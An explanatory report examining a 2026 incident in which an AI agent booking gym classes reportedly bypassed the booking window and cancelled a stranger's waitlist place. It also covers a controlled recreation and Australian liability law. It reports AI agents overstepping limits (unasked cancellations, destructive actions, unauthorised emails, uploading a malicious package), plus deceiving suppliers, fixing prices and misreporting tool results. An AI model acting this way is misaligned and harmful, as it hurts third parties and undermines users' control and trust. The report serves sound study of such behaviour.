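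Without giving technical detail, the provider could have said that it had received a report and had repaired the fault or was still working on it. It could also have said whether its records showed any other members losing places this way. When a repair will take a long time, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving advice in the meantime on how to make misuse less likely or less harmful. For a booking system, that could be as simple as asking gyms to watch for unexplained cancellations.

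Secrecy protects users much less once the provider has repaired its server, because members have no update to install and an attacker who reads about the flaw can no longer use it. The provider might still keep quiet to protect its reputation or on legal advice, but that would benefit the company more than its users.

Silence leaves members of Australian gyms without enough information to judge their own risk, which ISO lists among the main things disclosure should provide. Someone whose name vanished from a waitlist in the autumn cannot tell whether another person removed it. Gym owners also lack information when they choose a supplier or handle a complaint. A public advisory might be excessive for a few lost places in a queue, whatever the law on notifying members may require. A short message to the gyms that use the software would meet most of the need, and the provider may have sent one.

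The Australian Signals Directorate's guidelines, which are voluntary for private companies, call for looking for the root cause of a flaw and, as far as possible, removing every flaw of the same kind. They also call for central logs of requests that change data over the internet, which would help the provider find the people affected. No published account mentions anyone telling the displaced member what had happened.

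## How well is the story supported?

The account of the cancellation depends on Bird and the messages his agent sent him, because the provider has not discussed the flaw and nobody has publicly identified the displaced member. The account is coherent and nothing published contradicts its main points, but nobody independent of Bird has confirmed it.

### Where the evidence comes from

Bird gave an interview to ABC. The reporters were Cam Wilson and Rhiannon Hobbins, according to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*. The interview is the best evidence of what Bird wanted when he asked about the waitlist, since only he knows that. It is much weaker evidence of the cancellation, because he learned of that from the agent.

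ABC also published some of the chat messages. ACS reproduced an image of the technical exchange, credited to ABC, and The Next Web quoted a long passage that most outlets left out. In that WhatsApp message, sent at 8.48pm, the agent compared the unprotected cancellation function with the ones that had a check. It referred to the displaced member by an account identifier, apparently without a name.

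Messages written at the time are better evidence than someone's memory four months later. However, The Hacker News reported that Bird himself supplied the chat logs and screenshots, and the outlets relaying the ABC report do not explain how its journalists checked them. Checks matter because such material is now easy to fake. Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* describes a supposed whistleblower who used AI-generated evidence to support a viral post about an unnamed delivery company. That person posted under a pseudonym from a new account, whereas Bird spoke to reporters who could question him and had already told part of the story under his full name, so a hoax would have been much riskier for him.

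Bird's blog post is the earliest known account. He wrote it in the week of the Mythos announcement, which *That Mythos Moment*, by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, dates to early April. If he was right about the week, the bookings cannot have happened on 30 April, the date in the AI Incident Database. He later deleted the post, but a copy stored on 25 May survives. The copy is 11 weeks older than the ABC report, so Bird did not invent the flaws in response to that report or to the disclosures that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta made in the weeks before it.

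The post also matches the chat messages on a fairly technical point. Bird wrote that the agent had compared the faulty functions with "the ones that correctly enforced authorization", and the agent makes the same comparison in the 8.48pm message. Both the post and the messages came from Bird, so the match suggests that his story stayed consistent but does not independently confirm it.

The outlets disagree about the order of events. In the passage Schneier quotes, Bird asks about the waitlist and the agent then reports the cancellation. The Next Web says the agent had cancelled the entry before he asked. Either order fits the agent's remark that Bird had moved up "already". Timestamps for the agent's requests would show which order is right.

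### Later records of the incident

Several official-looking records describe the incident, but they do not confirm it. ASD published its notice one day after ABC's report, credited ABC with the story and did not mention any inquiry of its own. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists the incident in its monitor of AI incidents as *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026). It labels the entry's summary "AI generated" and warns readers in a disclaimer not to report the monitor's contents as the OECD's official views.

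| Record | What it draws on | New inquiries it mentions |
|---|---|---|
| ASD | ABC's report | None |
| AI Incident Database | ABC's report and Bird's post | None |
| OECD | News articles | None |
| Tidy | ABC's report and Bird's post | Asked Bird for an interview, which he declined |
| ACS | ABC's report | Asked OpenClaw's creator and outside experts for comment |
| Men's Fitness | ABC's report and Australian Signals Directorate guidance | None |
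| Fox News | ABC's report | Asked Anthropic for comment and got no reply |

Only some writers signaled that the story was uncertain. Engadget wrote that the agent "reportedly" removed someone, and the AI Incident Database used the same word in the title of its entry. Axios reported the story as fact. Schneier, who had long used this sort of case as a hypothetical in his talks, wrote, "It's happened." The Next Web counted dozens of outlets that picked up the story within a day, but together they provide no more evidence of the cancellation than a single report would.

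### Reasons for doubt

Many readers distrust the story because Bird works for a company that sells AI products. ACS found that the most upvoted comment in a Reddit discussion made this point, and a commenter on Schneier's blog objected that the source had "a financial interest in overselling" the technology. According to The Next Web, Engadget's Lawrence Bonk noted a related suspicion that stories about agents going too far also advertise what the agents can do.

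This suspicion fits the blog post fairly well, since Bird published it on Affinda's website and used it to argue that agents are worth the risk. It fits the ABC interview less well, because ABC printed only his first name and he was admitting that his agent had harmed a stranger. His job is a good reason to want outside confirmation, but people who work in AI are among the most likely to run such an agent.

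Tidy reported that Bird declined a BBC interview, writing that he was "unavailable to participate", and that he had deleted the post without explaining why. He might have done this because he had made up the story and other reporters had started calling, or because he had told the truth and disliked the attention. One commenter on Schneier's blog wanted him thrown out of his gym, and readers of Slashdot's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Website In First Known Australian Autonomous Cyber Attack* argued about whether he had committed a crime. He deleted the post between 25 May and 11 August, possibly before ABC had published anything. No outlet reports that he has retracted any of his story.

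Some readers thought a language model had written the post, and one reported that Pangram, an AI-text detector, classified it as AI-generated. Such detectors make mistakes, and they cannot be used to check whether the events in a text happened. Bird could have had a model write up something that happened to him. If he did, the exact wording is less reliable, because a model may add details or make them more precise. For example, the phrase "months outside the intended booking window" could be the model's rather than his.

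The differences between the post and the ABC report are more serious. In April, Bird wrote that the agent "could" cancel other members' reservations, but not that it had cancelled one. He also left out the move from fourth to third and the failed attempt to undo it. These omissions could mean that the story grew between April and August, but ABC had messages to work from as well as Bird's memory, so an embellished story would probably have required forged or altered messages. Bird also had an obvious reason to leave the cancellation out of a post on his employer's website, because it was embarrassing. His April wording also suggests some kind of test, since an agent usually has to try a cancellation to find out whether the server allows it.

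Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, gave a different reason for surprise, telling ACS that the latest models from the leading companies "will usually reject such kinds of behaviour". But he was speaking six months after the release of Opus 4.6. According to TechRepublic, Anthropic had warned in that model's system card, a document on its abilities and risks, that it was sometimes "overly agentic", taking risky actions without first asking permission. Aikido's recreation also makes the behaviour plausible, though it cannot show that the agent did this at Bird's gym.

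The provider's refusal to discuss the matter is almost no evidence either way. It could have denied the flaw and did not, but a company that never comments on security would give the same answer whether or not the flaw existed. The exchange suggests that ABC knew which software Bird's gym used, so its journalists could have checked parts of his account, although no outlet describes them doing so.

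### Would the gym have had to expose its waitlist?

A commenter on Schneier's blog argued that, if the story is true, "the gym must have exposed its full wait list to the internet" and let the agent pose as anyone.

The commenter is right that the software must have revealed something about other members. To cancel the first entry in the queue, the agent needed to know which entry was first and how to refer to it. The software could have revealed this without making the waitlist public, by sending it only to logged-in members and leaving out names and contact details. Members may not have noticed, because apps often receive more data than they display. The agent's use of an identifier for the displaced member is consistent with such a limited leak.

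Nor did the agent have to pose as anyone, since without an authorization check on cancelling, Bird's own login was enough.

None of the published accounts explains how the agent learned the identifier or the order of the queue. If the story is true, the software probably also disclosed more than it should have, a weakness that neither Bird nor the press has described.

The same commenter doubted that any gym would limit early bookings, since gyms want people to book. A limit makes sense when classes fill fast, because otherwise a few organised members could reserve the popular ones months ahead. On Slashdot, commenters mostly argued about whether getting past such weak controls counts as a hack. Few questioned whether the incident had happened, and several blamed careless web developers.

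### How much the agent's own word is worth

The agent told Bird that it had "tested" the flaw on the person in first position. This is weak evidence on its own, because language models sometimes describe actions they never took or fill a gap with something plausible. The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* gives a possible example. The blogger found that an Ars Technica article quoted him saying things he had never written. His site blocks AI tools, and he guesses that one of them could not open the page and made up the quotes.

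An agent that sent a real request can still be wrong about the result. A server might reply that it has accepted a cancellation and then fail to change the record. The agent would see only the reply unless it checked the record afterwards.

The reported move from fourth to third suggests that the agent did check the queue after the cancellation. If it did, and found Bird third, the queue had changed as it would after a real removal. The modest result also counts slightly in the story's favour, because an invented success would more likely have put him first, as he had hoped.

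The agent reported Bird's new position in the same message as the test, and it may have just subtracted one from four. A real change could also have had another cause, such as somebody ahead of Bird dropping out in the same few minutes. The outlets that relay ABC's report do not say whether Bird checked his position in the gym's own app. If he did so before and after the cancellation, he has evidence of the move that does not depend on the agent's report.

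### What would settle the matter

The provider's server logs would be the best evidence. If they are detailed enough, they would show whether Bird's account cancelled another member's entry, and whether the server then refused requests to put that person back. The 8.48pm message narrows the search to a short period on one evening. The provider may no longer have the logs, since many companies delete them after some months.

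A statement from the provider would also be strong evidence, because the provider would be admitting a fault in its own product. To support the whole story, the statement would have to confirm the cancellation as well as the missing check, since the flaw could have existed without the agent using it on anyone.

The displaced member could say whether they were first on a waitlist and then disappeared from it without cancelling. That would support the claim that they were removed, though it wouldn't establish who caused it. But this person may never have connected the lost place with a news story published months later.

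Bird may still have OpenClaw's log of the requests it sent and the replies it received. The log would be better evidence than the chat, although he could have altered it. His email to the provider would be harder to alter undetected, because the provider should also have a copy. It would show when he reported the flaw and whether he mentioned the cancellation, and either he or the provider could release it with the technical details removed.

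## Did the agent behave the same way in a controlled test?

The agent behaved in broadly the same way in a controlled test. On 25 August 2026, the security company Aikido reported that Claude Opus 4.6, running in OpenClaw, had bypassed a fictional gym's booking window in nine of ten runs and cancelled another member's booking in two. The test makes Bird's account more believable, but it is a poor guide to how often an ordinary booking request would lead to this behaviour, because Aikido's researchers directed the model to the site's API from the start.

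### How Aikido set up the test

Aikido built a test booking site with invented members and the two faults described in the news. Only the web page enforced its seven-day booking window, and the site did not check whether a booking belonged to the member cancelling it.

The researchers ran Opus 4.6 in OpenClaw version 2026.4.1, which The Hacker News dated to 1 April 2026. That was the month of Bird's bookings, though nobody has published which version he used. OpenClaw's developers had released another 168 versions by 25 August. Aikido left the model's safety training in place but turned off extended thinking, a mode in which the model reasons for longer before it answers.

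The ten conversations contained 1,130 messages and tool calls, according to TechRepublic, or an average of 113 each. A tool call is a single action by the agent, such as a request to the booking server. The agent therefore had many chances to try something new or to stop and ask.

The opening prompts are the weakest part of the design. The Hacker News pointed out that all ten told the model to examine the site's API or its backend, the part of the system behind the page. Several also mentioned the seven-day restriction while asking for consistent bookings. Aikido said that no prompt asked the model to exploit a vulnerability, and asking a model to examine an API is very different from asking it to break a rule. But the prompts that mentioned the restriction strongly hinted that the model might find a way around it in the API or backend.

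Aikido published no comparison runs in which the same agent, on the same site, got a plain request such as "book me into the Tuesday class". Those runs would have shown how often the agent looked for the API without the hint, and so how much the hint mattered.

### What the agent did

In five of the nine runs in which the agent got round the booking window, it did so after the user's first message, without further prompting.

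In the two runs with a cancellation, the agent removed another member's confirmed booking and then stopped on its own. The Hacker News quotes from the first run, in which all twelve places in the class were taken. When the agent cancelled one booking, the system automatically gave the place to the first member in the queue. The agent wrote afterwards that it should not have tried this on a real booking, and that the class was full again but one member had lost their spot. This was worse than in Melbourne, where the displaced member had only been in the queue.

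In both the real incident and the controlled test, the agent said it had been testing whether the cancellation would work, and it recognised the harm only afterwards. The explanation may be accurate, but such remarks are weak evidence of what led the agent to act, because a model produces them after the event in the same way as any other text.

Oliver Smith, the Aikido researcher quoted in the coverage, offered two possible causes. One is that a model's safeguards react too strongly when a user openly asks for something questionable and too weakly when a questionable step is only a way to carry out an innocent request. The other is that the model stops considering the ethics of a task during a long run of repeated actions.

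Aikido's data don't show which of the two ideas is right. Testing the first would require runs in which the user openly asked for the cancellation, and there were none. The five early bypasses are only weak evidence against the second, because an agent can make dozens of tool calls between user messages. Anthropic's refusal rates are some evidence against the first idea. On a set of harder but harmless requests, Opus 4.6 wrongly refused 0.04%, compared with 0.83% for Opus 4.5 and 8.50% for Sonnet 4.5. This suggests that Opus 4.6 doesn't overreact to explicit requests in general, although it might still do so when a request sounds like hacking.

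Aikido also examined 16 decision points and calculated how likely the model was to make its most probable choice at each. The average was 96.38%, so the agent's choices at those points were largely predictable. Two runs that begin the same way can still end quite differently, because small chances of a different choice add up over a long task. If an agent faced 16 such decisions in a row, each with that probability, it would make the most probable choice every time in only about 55% of runs (0.9638^16).

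### What ten runs can show

With only ten runs behind each result, the observed rates of 90% (nine out of ten) and 20% (two out of ten) could each be far from the true rate. The true rate is the share Aikido would find if it repeated the test thousands of times under the same conditions.

Suppose the agent cancels somebody's booking in a fraction *p* of all runs, and that the runs do not affect one another. The chance of seeing exactly two cancellations in ten runs is then

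45 × *p*² × (1 − *p*)⁸

where 45 is the number of ways to pick which two of the ten runs have the cancellation. Trying different values of *p* shows how many true rates fit the result tolerably well.

| True cancellation rate | Chance of exactly two in ten runs |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 7.5% |
| 10% | 19.4% |
| 20% | 30.2% |
| 30% | 23.3% |
| 50% | 4.4% |
| 60% | 1.1% |

A true rate of 20% best fits two cancellations in ten, but 10% and 30% fit nearly as well, and even 5% is quite possible. Statisticians usually express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. The "exact" version excludes rates so low that the chance of two or more cancellations is below 2.5%, and rates so high that the chance of two or fewer is below 2.5%. That leaves a range of roughly 3% to 56%.

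For the booking window, the same calculation gives a firmer result, roughly 55% to 100%. A fair coin lands heads nine or more times in ten tosses only about 1% of the time, so we can be fairly confident that, under Aikido's conditions, the agent would get round the limit more often than not. The range is too wide to tell whether it would do so in six runs out of ten or in nearly all of them.

More runs would help a good deal. Twenty cancellations in a hundred runs would have narrowed the interval to about 13% to 29%.

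Even the low end matters for judging Bird's story. If only 3% of such sessions ended with the agent cancelling a stranger's booking, most users would never see it happen, but OpenClaw was popular enough that it would happen to somebody. The press would then hear about that person and not the others.

The intervals account only for chance. They don't measure the larger uncertainty, which is how far an invented gym and a prompt about APIs differ from what happened in Melbourne.

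### How well the test matches Bird's case

According to the published accounts, Bird's agent found the way round the booking window by itself, whereas Aikido's started with directions to the API. The recreation is therefore mostly evidence of what Opus 4.6 does once it is looking at a badly protected system, and offers very little evidence of how often it would go looking for one. This problem affects the cancellations less than the bypasses, because knowing about a seven-day limit gives an agent no particular reason to remove another member.

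Extended thinking may be another difference between Aikido's test and Bird's case. Aikido's researchers expected more reasoning to lead to more refusals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 describes an "adaptive" mode in which the model decides how much to reason and, at the default effort level, uses extended thinking on most queries. Bird has not said how he configured his agent. If it reasoned at length before acting, Aikido's rate is probably too high for his situation.

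The model may also have suspected that the gym was fake. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, examined an early version of Opus 4.6 for Anthropic. When asked about a single conversation, the model recognised it as an evaluation 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet it mentioned the possibility of being tested in only 2.3% of interactions. So Aikido's agent may not have believed the site was real, even though it wrote of a "real" member. A suspicious model might behave better than usual, or might treat the site as a puzzle it was meant to solve, so it is unclear whether suspicion would have raised or lowered Aikido's numbers.

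Aikido sells security products and benefits when companies worry about weak APIs and unruly agents, which is a reason to look closely at its choice of prompts. There is less reason to doubt the counts, because the company put material from the evaluation in a public code repository where others can examine it. Its use of a site with both faults built in is easier to defend, since the purpose was to see what the agent would do with them, but a test on such a site cannot confirm what happened in Melbourne.

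The test shows that a leading company's model can cancel a stranger's booking unasked, which a sceptic could reasonably have doubted before August. The model did so in two of ten attempts, then apologised in much the same tone as Bird's agent. Anthropic treats its own simulated tests of agents similarly, calling them "early warning signs" and not real-world incidents. It mentions OpenClaw as an example of software that already gives agents broad permissions.

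### What Anthropic reported about Opus 4.6

Anthropic knew when it released Opus 4.6 that the model could be overly agentic, and warned of this in the system card. It judged the overall rate of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against what the model's developers or users intend, to be about the same as for Opus 4.5. Overly agentic behaviour in computer use was among the areas that had got worse, but not by enough to affect the decision to release.

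Some of the examples came from Anthropic staff who had used the model before its release. *Hardening the Agentic Perimeter*, a developer's article about the system card, lists cases in which the model acquired login tokens for service accounts, deleted files, or sent unauthorised emails to get past an obstacle. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* says that unauthorised emails also appear in a separate risk report, which Anthropic published five days after the model. These cases resemble the gym incident more closely than most of what the company tested, because the agent had a legitimate task, met an obstacle, and took a step that the user would probably have vetoed.

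Andon Labs, an outside tester, saw harsher behavior when it ran Opus 4.6 through Vending-Bench 2, a simulated year of running a vending machine business, mainly to measure the model's ability. The model set a record, but it also fixed prices with competitors, lied to suppliers and told a customer that a refund was coming while still debating whether to send the $3.50. Under its instructions, only its bank balance counted, and Anthropic advised developers to be more careful with wording like this than they had been with earlier models. As far as anyone knows, Bird gave his agent no such instruction. His agent also told him openly about the cancellation, so its behavior resembled the test in its disregard for third parties but not in deceit.

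An agent's account of its own actions may be wrong. In one test, Anthropic gave the model a tool that returned 492 for a sum whose correct answer was 491. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491. Anthropic traced the error to an answer the model had already computed and found no plan to deceive, although the model's internal activity suggested that it represented the report as false after writing it. Similarly, an agent that expects a cancellation to succeed might report success whatever the server replied. Aikido could check the server's replies because it ran its own server, but outsiders cannot do this in Bird's case.

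### Do newer models refuse?

OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, remarked that the latest models usually reject such behaviour. Aikido's results do not contradict this, because Opus 4.6 was no longer one of the latest models. They may even support his remark if he meant cancellations, since the agent made none in eight of the ten runs, but not if he meant ignoring the booking window, which it did in nine. The eight runs without a cancellation were not necessarily refusals, because in some of them the agent may never have considered cancelling anything.

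Some evidence does suggest improvement. In one coding test, Anthropic's Mythos Preview took destructive actions about half as often as the older Opus 4.6 (18–25% of cases, compared with 40–48%), according to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on Mythos Preview's system card. The testers used "prefills", meaning they wrote the start of the model's response and let it continue, so neither range is an everyday failure rate, but the comparison between the models is still informative. According to the same notes, Anthropic's monitoring found Mythos Preview getting round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single response, and an agent may produce a hundred of them in one errand, so the share of errands affected could be a good deal higher.

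Google's models did fairly well in a different kind of test. *Gram* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, put Gemini models through 17 simulated jobs that gave them an incentive to sabotage something, and they misbehaved in about 2–3% of runs. The researchers attributed many of those cases to "overeagerness", which included pursuing the goal too hard. This is roughly what went wrong at the gym, and the 2–3% rate is near the bottom of the range consistent with Aikido's two cancellations. But the jobs were too different to read much into the match.

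The summer's security tests point the other way. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the UK AI Security Institute's account of a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, or about 8%, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. Of the 19 actions the institute counted, 17 came from Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model than the one Bird used, and two came from OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. TechRepublic notes that these exercises were deliberately permissive. A model told to break into systems is also in a very different position from one told to book a class.

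Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about its own incidents. It found "recklessness", which it defined as a willingness to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task, and considered these cases more serious than any recklessness described in its earlier system cards. The case that worried it most also involved Mythos 5, which went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. Anthropic also found that its models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet. That excuse doesn't apply to Bird's agent, which was booking real classes for a real user.

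Steinberger's remark fits best when a user asks for something improper and the model can refuse, and he may well be right about most requests to most new models. But Bird says he never asked for the cancellation. The agent carried it out without being asked, during a task that looked harmless. Testing whether newer models still do this would require running them on a site like Aikido's, with a plain booking request and far more than ten attempts.

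## Who could be held responsible under Australian law?

On the published facts, Bird probably committed no crime when his agent cancelled the stranger's waitlist place, because prosecutors would have to prove that he knew the cancellation was unauthorised. The displaced member may have a civil claim, most plausibly against the gym, but the loss is too small to be worth suing over.

Most of the coverage that discusses liability relies on one lawyer, Hayden Delaney, whom The Next Web describes as a technology and privacy partner at the law firm Thomsons. He told ABC that only a legal person, such as a human being or a company, can be liable, and that software is not one. He said the user who set the task, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model and the operator of the vulnerable system might be liable. In his view, liability would depend on the scope of the user's permission,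 how foreseeable the risks were and whether anyone was acting in trade or commerce. Delaney called this an "unknown area of liability in Australia".

The word "agent" is misleading here because, in law, an agent is a person who acts for someone else, the principal, and whose authorised acts can bind the principal. *Agency reimagined* (2026), an article by the law firm Thomson Geer, points out that an AI agent is neither a human nor a legal person, which makes it hard to fit into that doctrine. A court would therefore probably look at what Bird himself did and knew, rather than simply treat the program's acts as his.

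### Bird and the computer offences

Part 10.7 of the Commonwealth Criminal Code contains the federal computer offences. The Australian Government's *Criminal Code Act 1995* (2026) gives the text in force on 14 March 2026, shortly before the incident. Two of the offences could apply to the cancellation.

| | Section 478.1 | Section 477.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Causing unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data | Causing unauthorised modification of any data held in a computer |
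| Intention | The person intends the access or modification | No express requirement |
| Knowledge | The person knows it is unauthorised | The person knows it is unauthorised |
| Recklessness | Not enough | Enough, but only as to whether the change impairs data or access to it |
| Maximum penalty | 2 years in prison | 10 years in prison |

Victoria, where Bird lives, has an offence almost identical to section 478.1. Section 247G of its Crimes Act 1958, quoted in full in Criminal Solicitors Melbourne's *Unauthorised Access to or Modification of Restricted Data*, requires the same intention and knowledge and carries the same two-year maximum. It is a summary offence, so a magistrate decides the case without a jury. Doogue's *Unauthorised Access to or Modification of Restricted Data* lists the possible defences as a dispute about the facts, proof of authorisation, and proof that the data was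 not restricted. Doogue's *Unauthorised Modification of Data to Cause Impairment (State)* describes Victoria's counterpart to section 477.2 as deliberate interference with data. The federal offences do not displace the state ones, so prosecutors could use either.

Some elements would be fairly easy to prove. "Modification" includes removing data, so cancelling a waitlist entry qualifies. A person "causes" a modification if their conduct substantially contributes to it, and Bird gave the agent the task and, presumably, the use of his account.

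The cancellation was probably unauthorised too. Under the Code, the test is whether the person was entitled to cause the particular modification. Tiarsmith (2026) wrote in *He Just Wanted a Gym Reservation* that there was "no breach of Andrew's authorization" because he was a paying member with a legitimate request, but membership entitled Bird to manage his own bookings, not to cancel someone else's. The server's acceptance of the request did not give him that entitlement.

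Prosecutors would struggle to prove Bird's state of mind. Under the Code's general rules, a person intends a result if they mean to bring it about or are aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. Bird had asked whether he could move up, and he learned of the cancellation only afterwards. The agent's messages show that it had found a missing check, but not that Bird knew of it beforehand. The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* calls the cancellation "a petty crime", which is imprecise if no person had the required intention and knowledge.

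The best argument against Bird comes from the security researcher Florian Roth, who, according to The Next Web, objected on X that Bird had explicitly asked about reaching first place when no legitimate feature allowed it. A prosecutor could add that the agent had just told Bird it could get round the booking window. A court might infer from this that he expected the agent to break another rule.

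This argument depends on the order of events, which the outlets report differently. The Next Web reports that the agent had already cancelled the place when Bird asked his question. If so, the question cannot have caused the cancellation, and only his earlier request to book classes could have contributed.

Even if Bird asked first and suspected that the agent might misbehave, that suspicion would be closer to recklessness than to knowledge. Under the Code, recklessness means being aware of a substantial risk and taking it without justification. Delaney thought existing law could apply to someone who acted recklessly, but under both federal offences Bird would also have to know that the modification was unauthorised. Bird's attempt to reverse the cancellation is further evidence that he had not wanted it.

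The early bookings could be harder for a user in Bird's position to defend. Adding data also counts as modification, so a user who learns that an agent can book outside the permitted window and tells it to go ahead plainly intends the change. The dispute would then be about whether the gym's rule or the software's behaviour determined what the user was entitled to do. No published message shows Bird giving such an instruction after he learned about the window.

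### Was the waitlist "restricted data"?

Section 478.1 and its Victorian counterpart apply only to restricted data, which both define as computer data to which "an access control system" limits access. The booking software apparently had no authorization check for cancellations, so it is debatable whether the waitlist met this definition.

The defence could argue that nothing was restricted for Bird, because he had a valid login and the server let any member cancel any entry. On this view, Parliament aimed the offence at people who defeat a barrier, and the gym's software had no barrier to cancelling another member's entry. If the wording is truly ambiguous, courts may also prefer the reading that favours the accused.

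The prosecution could reply that the definition concerns access to the data and does not require the software to control every possible action. If members had to log in to see the waitlist, an access control system restricted it. An older Parliament of Australia summary labels section 478.1 "Hacking password protected data", which suggests that a password is enough. The software also checked permission when someone made a booking or joined a waitlist, so these records did have access controls, although with a gap.

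The prosecution's reading seems better, because the definition does not require the system to have restricted the particular defendant. The defence's reading would also leave out many cases where an employee or customer with a valid login changes other people's records. But the prosecution's argument would be much weaker if the server showed the waitlist even to people who had not logged in, and no published account settles whether it did.

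A defendant who won this argument could still be liable under section 477.2, which also covers unrestricted data. Deleting a genuine entry arguably impaired the reliability of the waitlist, because the list no longer showed who was next. Bird's main defence to either charge is therefore that he did not know about the cancellation in advance.

### Civil claims against Bird

The displaced member had no contract with Bird and would probably have to sue him for negligence. The member could argue that Bird should have foreseen trouble once the agent found a way round one of the gym's rules, and that he could have told it to ask before changing anything. Bird could reply that it was not foreseeable that the agent would delete a stranger's entry to carry out a booking request.

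The larger obstacle is the size and type of the loss. Courts are cautious about negligence claims for purely financial loss, where nobody was injured and no property was damaged. Suppose a place in the class was worth $30, and the displaced member had a 70% chance of getting one from the front of the queue but only a 10% chance after rejoining at the back. The cancellation then cost them

(0.70 − 0.10) × $30 = $18

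The fee to file a claim could easily exceed the member's financial loss. A member who paid a flat monthly fee and went to another class instead may have been annoyed but lost no money.

The gym has a more practical remedy under its contract with Bird. The contract's terms are not public, because nobody has named the gym, but such contracts often forbid misuse of the booking system and make members responsible for what happens through their accounts. If Bird's did, the gym could warn him or suspend his booking rights without proving what he intended.

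### The makers of OpenClaw and Claude

The criminal case against either developer is very weak. Nothing suggests that Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, or anyone at Anthropic knew about the booking. Section 478.4 of the Criminal Code makes it a separate offence to supply data, including programs, with the intention that it be used in a serious computer offence. Someone who releases a general-purpose assistant ordinarily has no such intention.

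OpenClaw is free and supplied "as is" under a licence that disclaims liability for damage, according to Claw Times, citing Business Insider. The disclaimer might defeat a claim by Bird, but it would not bind the displaced member, who never agreed to it. The member would still have to show that the developers of a free program owed a duty of care to strangers affected by its use. A claim under consumer law would also depend on whether the developers had supplied the program in trade or commerce.

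Consumer law fits Anthropic more easily because it sells a service. Businesses that supply services to Australian consumers must use due care and skill, whatever their contracts say. However, it is unclear which terms governed Bird's use. The Next Web reports that Anthropic cut Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in April because of the running costs, and Bird has not said whether he used a subscription or paid by usage.

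Bird could try to argue that a model that cancels strangers' bookings falls short of due care and skill. He could cite Anthropic's published warning that Opus 4.6 was sometimes overly agentic as evidence that the company could foresee this kind of behaviour, but Anthropic could cite the same warning as evidence that it told users about it. Bird lost nothing he could easily put a price on, and the displaced member was not Anthropic's customer.

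The Australian Government's online guide *AI and Australian law* lists product liability among the laws that may apply when AI systems malfunction. Those rules mainly provide compensation for injuries and property damage, so they are much less relevant to a lost place in a queue than they would be if an agent had broken a heating system.

The law firm Mallesons advises that Australian organisations will in many cases be liable for what their AI agents do. This advice fits a company that uses an agent in its business better than a developer whose customer uses one at home. If a gym's own agent had deleted the entry, the gym would have struggled to avoid liability by blaming the software.

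### The gym and the software provider

"The operator of the vulnerable system" could mean the gym or the software provider. The displaced member's best claim is probably against the gym, because they had a contract with it. The gym has to provide its services, including booking, with due care and skill. The member could argue that it failed to do so by using software that lets customers delete each other's places. The gym could answer that it reasonably relied on a specialist supplier and had no way to see the fault. Its terms may also say that a waitlist place does not guarantee entry, which would reduce any compensation.

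If the gym had known before the class, putting the member back at the front of the queue would have been a suitable remedy. After the class, a free session would have covered most realistic losses.

The gym might in turn have a claim against the provider. Under Australian consumer law, a business generally counts as a consumer when it buys services costing $100,000 or less, so a gym paying for booking software may benefit from the same guarantee of due care and skill. A missing authorization check is a well-known mistake and inexpensive to fix, which would help the gym show that the provider was careless. The gym would also have to show a loss of its own, such as refunds or staff time spent on complaints.

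The displaced member could also sue the provider directly for negligence. The member would have to persuade a court that the provider owed a duty to protect individual gym users from small financial losses, which would again be harder than proving carelessness. The provider could argue that the agent's act, not the missing check, was the real cause of the loss. That argument is not very strong, since authorization checks exist to stop this kind of request.

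### Privacy law

The federal Privacy Act 1988 requires the organisations it covers to take reasonable steps to protect personal information from misuse, loss and unauthorised access, modification or disclosure. A waitlist entry linked to an identifiable member is personal information, and deleting it without permission is arguably the kind of thing the duty is meant to prevent. An organisation would breach the duty only if it had not taken reasonable steps, such as testing the software. The Act probably does not apply to Bird, because it does not cover what individuals do in their personal or household affairs.

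The Act has long exempted most businesses with an annual turnover of $3 million or less. The government agreed in principle in 2023 to abolish this exemption, but Parliament kept it when amending the Act in 2024. A small software provider might therefore have no duty under the Act. A small gym is less likely to be exempt, because the exemption does not cover businesses that provide a health service and hold health information. The federal privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, counts gyms as health service providers, and many gyms ask new members about injuries and medical conditions.

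An organisation covered by the Act must also notify the regulator and the people affected when someone accesses or discloses personal information without authority, or when the information is lost in a way likely to expose it. This duty applies only if a reasonable person would conclude that serious harm to someone is likely. The cancelled entry almost certainly does not meet these conditions, because deleting information does not by itself expose it to anyone, and losing a place in a queue is not serious harm.

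The information the software revealed about other members could matter more. The agent obtained the displaced member's account identifier and place in the queue. If the software also disclosed names and class times, a stalker could have used it to find somebody on a particular evening, which could be serious harm. An organisation that suspects a notifiable breach must assess it, normally within 30 days. The provider would need to examine everything the flaw exposed, including anything exposed to people other than Bird.

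Since 10 June 2025, individuals have also been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy, as *Policy Pulse* notes. The invasion must be both serious and either intentional or reckless. The displaced member would therefore have little chance of succeeding against Bird, and a provider that was only careless would not be liable.

Regulators have so far pursued much larger failures. In October 2025 the Federal Court ordered the pathology company Australian Clinical Labs to pay A$5.8 million, the first civil penalties under the Privacy Act. The privacy regulator received reports of 1,113 data breaches in 2024, so a single lost waitlist place would probably not be a priority.

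### Protection for people who report flaws

Bird told the software provider about the flaw, but Australian law gave him no special protection for doing so. *Policy Pulse* reported in February 2026 that the federal computer offences had no safe harbour to protect people who find and report flaws in good faith. A separate rule restricts how the authorities can use information that organisations voluntarily give the National Cyber Security Coordinator during an incident. That rule could help a company that reports an attack, but not an outsider who reports a flaw.

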